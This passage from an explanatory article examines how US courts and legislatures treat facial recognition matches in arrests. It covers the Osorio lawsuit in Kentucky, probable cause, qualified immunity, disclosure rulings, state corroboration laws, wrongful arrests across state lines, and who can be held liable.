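The Massachusetts figures show that investigations are seldom that urgent. Judges there issued orders for 37 of the 45 searches in the 2024 report, or about one every eleven days statewide. Many were for crimes such as cheque fraud and larceny, where a day's delay would rarely matter. The judges in New Orleans could presumably have managed a similar workload if someone had explained the technology to them. Their objection was still reasonable, because a judge who doesn't understand face searches is likely to approve whatever the police submit. The Massachusetts reports don't show how many requests judges refused, so it's hard to tell how closely judges examine them.

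In a real emergency, someone outside the police can review the search afterwards without slowing it down. Outside review is worthwhile because people inside the police who might object often have a reason not to. The New York detective needed to identify a suspect and thanked the marshal for his help. In New Orleans, officers received alerts for two years, and the practice became a public controversy only when a newspaper reported it. EPIC's Agaro goes further, concluding from New Orleans that police who broke modest limits should lose the technology altogether. Kirkpatrick's proposal for a city-run system would at least put the records in public hands, but the police would still be authorising their own use of it unless someone else had to approve it.

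An outside reviewer also needs a way to find searches that the police didn't report. Clearview AI's software could still produce a report of the fire marshal's search results in November 2024, five months after the search. A city could require every supplier, including a nonprofit like Project NOLA, to send its logs of searches and alerts directly to an auditor, who would compare them with the approvals on file and ask about any search without one. The auditor would still miss searches on systems whose owners didn't provide logs, so the city would need to forbid officers to accept matches from those owners.

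The reviewer would also need the power to compel answers. Morales ordered prosecutors to disclose when and how police had altered Ahmed's photograph. Four months later they still had not done so, and she could respond by dismissing the case. An auditor who could only write a report would have had less leverage over them.

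## Florence, Kentucky: whether a match can justify an arrest, and who is liable

In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky addressed whether a face match is a good enough reason to arrest someone, in a lawsuit brought by a man police had jailed for a cheque fraud he did not commit. The judge in Zuhdi Ahmed's New York prosecution never had to decide that question, because the case ended over late disclosure.

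### The arrest of Alain Vizcay Osorio

Ryan Kilmer, a detective in Florence, Kentucky, concluded that Alain Vizcay Osorio had tried to cash a fraudulent cheque at a bank. Police arrested Osorio in 2024, according to ID Tech, which cites Reuters. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025, after Osorio showed that he was not at the bank at the time.

Osorio is suing Kilmer for false arrest and malicious prosecution. He alleges that Kilmer relied on facial recognition alone, although the Florence police treat a match only as an investigative lead. Kilmer denies doing anything wrong and has asked the court to dismiss the case.

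On 6 November, Judge S. Chad Meredith refused, writing that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone has committed a crime.

That sentence doesn't settle whether an examiner's agreement with the software counts as corroboration. The argument that it does is poor, since the examiner has only looked at the same two faces, but a detective in a later case could still make it on the grounds that the conclusion no longer rests on the software alone.

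### How strong the evidence has to be

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution requires police to have probable cause for an arrest, which means enough facts to make a reasonable person think the suspect committed a crime. The Supreme Court has called this a "fair probability" and has refused to put a percentage on it, but the chance of guilt can be below 50%. In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), the Court allowed police to arrest all three men in a car that contained cocaine, though the drugs might have belonged to only one of them.

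The earlier example of 10 million photographs allows a rough comparison with a face match. If the culprit was in the database, about one in eleven candidates on the list was the culprit. After a reviewer checked the list, the figure was about one in four.

Suppose police then put an approved candidate in a photo lineup and the witness picks them. In the experiment at Notre Dame, people shown a lineup with the real culprit got it right 55% of the time. They picked an innocent look-alike from the largest database 20.2% of the time. The witness is therefore about 2.7 times as likely to pick a guilty suspect as an innocent one:

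55 / 20.2 ≈ 2.7

Before the lineup, the odds that the candidate is the culprit are 1 to 3. Afterwards they are 2.7 to 3, a probability of about 48%. If there was only an even chance that the culprit was in the database, the probability is about 14% before the lineup and 30% after it.

These figures are only illustrative because they combine two experiments on members of the public. They suggest that a match from a large database may fall well short of probable cause, and that a lineup can bring the police close to what courts accept, even though the suspect is more likely to be innocent than guilty.

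Some matches are far more reliable. About 99.5% of the alerts from London's live cameras in the year to September 2025 were correct. That is more accurate than most eyewitnesses, and it seems enough to establish a fair probability. A rule that a match alone can never justify an arrest is therefore hard to defend on grounds of accuracy.

It is easier to defend on practical grounds. A detective with a picture from a bank camera usually doesn't know how often a search like that goes wrong, and the judge who signs the warrant knows even less. Corroboration may also take little work. Prosecutors dropped the case because of Osorio's alibi, which police could perhaps have found before arresting him.

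### Why the detective did not get immunity

Osorio can sue because a federal civil rights law lets people claim damages from state and local officials who violate their constitutional rights. A defence called qualified immunity protects officials unless they violated a right that was "clearly established" at the time, meaning that any reasonable officer would have known the conduct was unlawful. The defence is meant to spare officers from paying damages for failing to predict what a court would later decide.

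Kilmer used this defence, arguing that Osorio had not shown a violation of clearly established law. The argument is serious because few courts have ruled on arrests based on face matches. But the rules that an arrest needs probable cause, and that an officer may not mislead a judge to get a warrant, are much older than the software. They would offer little protection if officers could avoid liability for breaking them with any new tool until a court had ruled on that tool.

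A warrant normally gives the officer further protection, since a judge has already looked at the evidence. The officer loses that protection if they deliberately or recklessly left out something important. To decide whether an omission was important, the court considers whether the application would still show probable cause with the false statements removed and the missing facts added.

Meredith found "good reason" to think that no judge would have issued the warrant if Kilmer had "painted a full picture" of how he came to identify Osorio. Kilmer therefore does not have immunity at this stage.

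This does not mean that Kilmer has lost. When a defendant asks for a dismissal, the judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true. Osorio still has to prove several of them:

- The match was all that Kilmer had. If he also had a bank employee who recognised Osorio, for example, the case would look quite different.
- Kilmer left important facts out of the warrant application deliberately or recklessly. Carelessness is not enough.
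- A complete application would not have shown probable cause.
- For malicious prosecution, Kilmer influenced the decision to bring charges. Osorio must also show that the case ended without a conviction, which should be easy because prosecutors dropped it.

Kilmer can raise immunity again once the evidence has been gathered. American law also allows an official to appeal against a refusal of immunity before trial, which can delay a case by a year or more.

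### Why Porcha Woodruff lost

Fifteen months earlier, Judge Levy had ruled for the Detroit officer who got a warrant for Porcha Woodruff. The same federal law applies to both cases. Michigan and Kentucky are also in the same federal appeals circuit, the Sixth, so the same precedents bind both judges, though neither has to follow the other's ruling. The difference between the rulings is more likely to come from the evidence and how far each case had progressed.

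One obvious difference in the evidence was that the victim in Detroit had picked Woodruff in a photo lineup. Courts in the Sixth Circuit generally treat an eyewitness identification as enough for probable cause, unless the officer has reason to think the witness is lying or mistaken. Woodruff therefore had to show that the officer, LaShauntia Oliver, knew of such a reason or had recklessly hidden something that would have changed the magistrate's decision.

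Oliver's omissions from the request gave Woodruff some support for this. But Levy thought that omitting the tattoo might have been no worse than negligent, and negligence does not defeat a warrant. Woodruff also could not use facts that came out later. Her pregnancy was decisive evidence that she was the wrong woman, but Oliver did not know about it when applying for the warrant. According to the order of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the analysis of probable cause covered only the final, approved warrant, so earlier drafts of the request did not matter either.

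The two cases were also at different stages. Levy ruled on summary judgment, which comes after the parties have exchanged documents and questioned witnesses under oath. Woodruff therefore had to point to evidence, whereas Osorio has only had to make allegations. But a judge who grants summary judgment must read the evidence in the way that most favours the losing side, and Levy thought Woodruff's case failed even on that reading. Woodruff had also declined to adopt the ACLU's arguments about how a face search taints a lineup, which might have helped her challenge the identification.

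The lineup probably explains most of the difference. If Osorio's allegations are right, Kilmer had no evidence but the match. Oliver also had a witness who had spent hours with the culprit. The law gives that witness's choice a lot of weight, probably more than it deserves after a face search.

Together, the two rulings could encourage detectives who want to avoid being sued to hold a quick lineup after every match and investigate no further. An appeal court could remove that incentive by requiring officers to tell the magistrate that the suspect was in the lineup because of a software match.

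### A murder case in Cleveland

An officer who leaves a face search out of a warrant application may also lose the evidence the warrant produces. This happened, at least at first, in *State v. Tolbert*, a murder case in Cleveland, Ohio.

During the investigation into the killing of Blake Story, a search with Clearview AI's software returned "multiple photos of multiple people", including Qeyeon Tolbert, according to the ACLU of Ohio. Detectives focused on Tolbert and got a warrant to search his home, where they found a gun that they said was the murder weapon. Biometric Update's *Ohio case could redefine legal standards for police use of facial recognition* reports that they had not told the judge about the face search.

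At a hearing in January 2025, Judge Richard McMonagle threw out the evidence from the search of the house. He compared the match to an anonymous tip, which is not enough for probable cause by itself, according to Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case*. The defence had also cited a statement on Clearview's own website that its results are not admissible in court, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)*. Prosecutors appealed to Ohio's Eighth District Court of Appeals.

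Police can treat a face match like an anonymous tip, which they can use if they confirm enough of it. But unlike the accuracy of anonymous informants, the accuracy of face searches on a given kind of image can be measured. A judge who had those figures might give a match more or less weight than a tip. In Cleveland, the judge who issued the warrant did not know there was a match.

The omission matters legally because courts often admit evidence from a defective warrant if the police relied on it in good faith, but that exception does not help an officer who misled the judge. The NACDL, an association of American criminal defence lawyers, argued in a brief filed with the ACLU that the judge was right to exclude the evidence because the warrant resulted from the detective's deliberate or reckless false statements.

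Excluding evidence can let a murderer go free. If the gun was the murder weapon, the match was probably correct. The rule also does nothing for someone like Osorio, whose case never reached a trial. It protects innocent people indirectly. A detective who expects to lose a murder case by hiding a face search has a strong reason to disclose it, and a judge can then ask about the other candidates before signing a warrant.

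### What the defence may see

In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court dealt with disclosure after an arrest. Detectives investigating a robbery at a mobile phone shop had sent the shop's video to the New York police. An examiner there took a still from it, ran a search and reported Francisco Arteaga as a possible match. Two witnesses then picked him from photographs.

Arteaga's lawyers asked for the details of the search, including the software and its error rates, the original image and any edited version, the other candidates, and the examiner's qualifications. The trial judge refused, but the appeals court reversed that decision and ordered the prosecution to hand over the information because the defence needed it to test whether the identification was reliable.

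Each item on that list could expose a different mistake. The original image might show that the examiner had edited a face. The candidate list might contain someone who lived near the shop and had robbed others. A low rank or score for Arteaga would raise the question of why the examiner passed over the people above him, which was also a question in Robert Williams's case. Without these items, a defence lawyer can only argue that the software sometimes makes mistakes, and a prosecutor can reply that it is usually right.

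The ruling binds only New Jersey's courts, and it helps only defendants who know there was a facial recognition search, which some never find out. Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction* describes how police reports can hide the use of software behind phrases such as "upon review of surveillance footage and subsequent investigation". Parallel construction means building a second, ordinary-looking trail of evidence so that nobody asks about the first. By the time the defence lawyer sees the file, it contains a witness's identification of the defendant, or something police found in the defendant's house. The lawyer challenges that evidence and has no reason to ask how the police got the defendant's name.

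An omission of this kind also stops later checks from working. The prosecutor can't ask for the candidate list, and the trial judge can't order its disclosure. An appeal court considers only the trial record. Most American defendants plead guilty, so there may be no trial at which a detective has to explain under oath how the investigation began. An innocent person who gets the charges dropped may still not know whom to sue.

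### Laws that require corroboration

A few American states have written a corroboration rule into law, which spares each defendant from having to persuade a judge that a match is weak. Jones (2026), in *The Face of Criminality*, treats probable cause requirements as one group of the states' restrictions on facial recognition. The rules in this group vary in ways that matter:

- Washington does not allow a match to be the sole basis for probable cause. Police may use it together with other evidence, and nothing in that wording excludes a lineup.
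- Maryland has required additional, independently obtained evidence since October 2024. A defence lawyer could argue that a lineup is not independent if the software chose the suspect, but the police could answer that the witness's memory is.
- Virginia does not allow police to put a match in a warrant application as grounds for probable cause. They have to make their case without it.
- Indiana's law, which came into force in 2026, applies before the lineup. Police need other evidence against the person before they show a witness the photograph.

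Virginia's rule sounds the strictest, but it may lead police to leave the face search out of an application, which makes a lineup look like independent evidence. Police could avoid this by mentioning the search as background and establishing probable cause by other means, if the courts interpret the rule to allow that.

Indiana's approach deals best with the problem in Woodruff's case. Under such a rule, police could not have held Woodruff's lineup, and Oliver would have had no identification to put in her request. The order of events also matters because a witness who picks an innocent person may then remember that person's face instead of the culprit's, and later evidence can't undo this. Detroit's similar rule comes from a temporary settlement, not a law.

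New Jersey may be next to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants. ID Tech reports that a legislative committee there has advanced a bill to do so.

Such a rule could slow police down when a dangerous suspect might strike again, but they have options other than arrest. American police may briefly stop and question someone on reasonable suspicion, which requires less evidence than probable cause, and a good match may be enough for that. They can also watch the suspect or ask where the suspect was at the time of the crime. Asking Osorio that question might have been enough to prevent the arrest.

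### Angela Lipps and arrests across state lines

In all of these cases, police in one place had to decide how much weight to give a match as evidence. If the suspect lives in another state, officers who know nothing about the match carry out the arrest.

Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother from Tennessee, spent six months in jail after a false match in a North Dakota investigation. She alleges that North Dakota police treated the match as probable cause without any corroborating evidence (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*). She is suing the city of Fargo over the arrest and claiming $10 million (Charles, 2026, *Tennessee Woman Sues For $10M After False AI Facial Recognition Match*).

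Kimberlee Williams also lost six months. In June 2021 she was with her daughter on a food delivery to a military base in Oklahoma when police arrested her over fraudulent bank withdrawals in Maryland, where she had never been, as the ACLU's *Kimberlee Williams Wrongful Arrest* describes. Several people had passed the match along before it reached a judge. The ACLU of Maryland gives this account:

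1. A bank investigator sent a picture of the unknown woman to Crimedex, a national mailing list of police and private investigators.
2. Someone on the list ran a face search and replied with Williams's name and photograph.
3. The bank investigator wrote to a detective in Montgomery County, Maryland, that "facial recognition software" had flagged Williams.
4. The detective did nothing to corroborate the match and applied for an arrest warrant, without telling the judge about the face search.

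The detective could not have known how good the search was, because someone outside the case ran it. Everyone involved could also assume that someone else had checked the result. A warrant then made the result look official to the officers in Oklahoma.

American law addresses this handover but mostly protects the arresting officers. In *Whiteley v. Warden* (1971), the Supreme Court held that an arrest based on another force's bulletin is unlawful if that force had no probable cause. The arresting officers may reasonably assume that the bulletin or warrant is sound, so they are seldom liable. Responsibility falls on whoever applied for the warrant, who may be far away.

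Courts in the state where police make the arrest offer a wrongly matched suspect little help. Before sending the suspect to another state, a judge checks that the papers are in order, that the suspect faces a charge and that this is the person named in the request. The judge does not reconsider probable cause. The identity check does not catch a false match, because the warrant names the person in custody. Guillermo Ibarrola had a similar problem in Buenos Aires, where his identity card agreed with the mistaken warrant. Suspects can try to show that they were not in the other state at the time of the crime, but the evidence has to be strong, and bank records and witnesses are hard to collect from a cell.

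Distance seems to make these mistakes last longer. Woodruff spent less than a day in custody, partly because the officer on her case worked in the same city, saw her and realised the mistake. Jalil Richardson, who was wanted by police 400 miles away in Jacksonville, spent about 80 days in jail. A video call between the investigator and the suspect on the day of the arrest would cost almost nothing, and might have freed some of these people much sooner if their appearance showed they were the wrong person.

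Williams has filed three administrative complaints against police departments in Maryland. The state generally allows three years for a civil rights lawsuit, and hers might have come too late because the arrest was five years ago. Someone who learns of a hidden face search only after the deadline may have no claim left.

### Who can be sued, and who has paid

In Reno, Nevada, a police officer arrested Jason Killinger, a visitor to the Peppermill casino, after the casino's private facial recognition system flagged him. The casino has settled with Killinger on undisclosed terms, but his case against the officer continues and he is also suing the city, according to IBTimes UK's *Innocent Man Sues City After AI Misidentification Leads to Arrest*. *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance* (Burt, 2026) reports that the ACLU and the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly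 convicted people, have since taken up the case.

The table lists what someone in the position of Killinger, Osorio or Lipps would generally have to show against each party, and what has happened in the American lawsuits so far.

| Party | What the claimant has to show | Results so far |
|---|---|---|
| Examiner | Deliberately or recklessly gave false information that led to the arrest | Not a defendant when the court ruled in Woodruff's case |
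| Detective | Arrested without probable cause or misled the judge, and broke clearly established law | Oliver won. The cases against Kilmer and the Reno officer continue |
| Supervisor | Took part in the violation personally. Being in charge is not enough | The captain who approved Woodruff's warrant request was not a defendant when the court ruled |
| City | Its policy, custom or lack of training caused the violation | Detroit paid Robert Williams $300,000 without admitting liability. Fargo and Reno are being sued |
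| Operator of the database or search system | Its own conduct helped cause the arrest | The Peppermill casino settled. Robert Dillon sued the Pinellas sheriff and later dropped the claim |
| Software vendor | A defect in the product, or negligence, caused the arrest | No ruling against a vendor in any of these cases |

No court has yet found any of these parties liable in the Detroit, Florence, Fargo, Reno or Florida cases. Compensation has come from settlements, and in Britain the Metropolitan Police also settled with Shaun Thompson. Settlements compensate people sooner and can change the rules, as Detroit's did, but they leave other courts without a decision to follow. An officer in a later case can then argue, as Kilmer did, that the law is not clearly established.

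Claims tend to end up against the detective because the detective applies for the warrant. Prosecutors have absolute immunity for deciding to bring charges, and judges have it for signing warrants. An examiner can argue that the report called the match only a lead. That defence is reasonable if the report was honest, but it means an examiner who carelessly picks the wrong face from 73 candidates will probably never have to explain the choice in court. An examiner who hides doubts about a match has a weaker defence, because police can't escape responsibility for a false statement by having an unsuspecting colleague swear to it.

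Cities do not have qualified immunity, but they are not automatically liable for what their officers do. A good written policy may protect the city but not the detective. Florence can point out that under its rules a match is only a lead, so the alleged arrest broke them. Osorio would have a better claim against the city if he could show that detectives routinely ignored the rule or that nobody had trained them in it. The court never reached that question in Woodruff's claim against Detroit, because both sides agreed in November 2024 to drop the city from the case.

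The operator of a shared database is less directly involved in the arrest. Claimants have to find out whose system produced the match before they can argue that its operator should have audited users or rejected poor images. Dillon's lawyers withdrew their first identification of the system, and claimants may have no way to identify it if nobody documented the search.

Vendors are harder still to hold liable. They can say that their software returned similar faces, as it should, and that police ignored the instructions. Clearview's disclaimer supports this defence. It also weakens the police's defence, because a detective who has read that the results are not admissible in court can't easily claim to have thought a match was proof.
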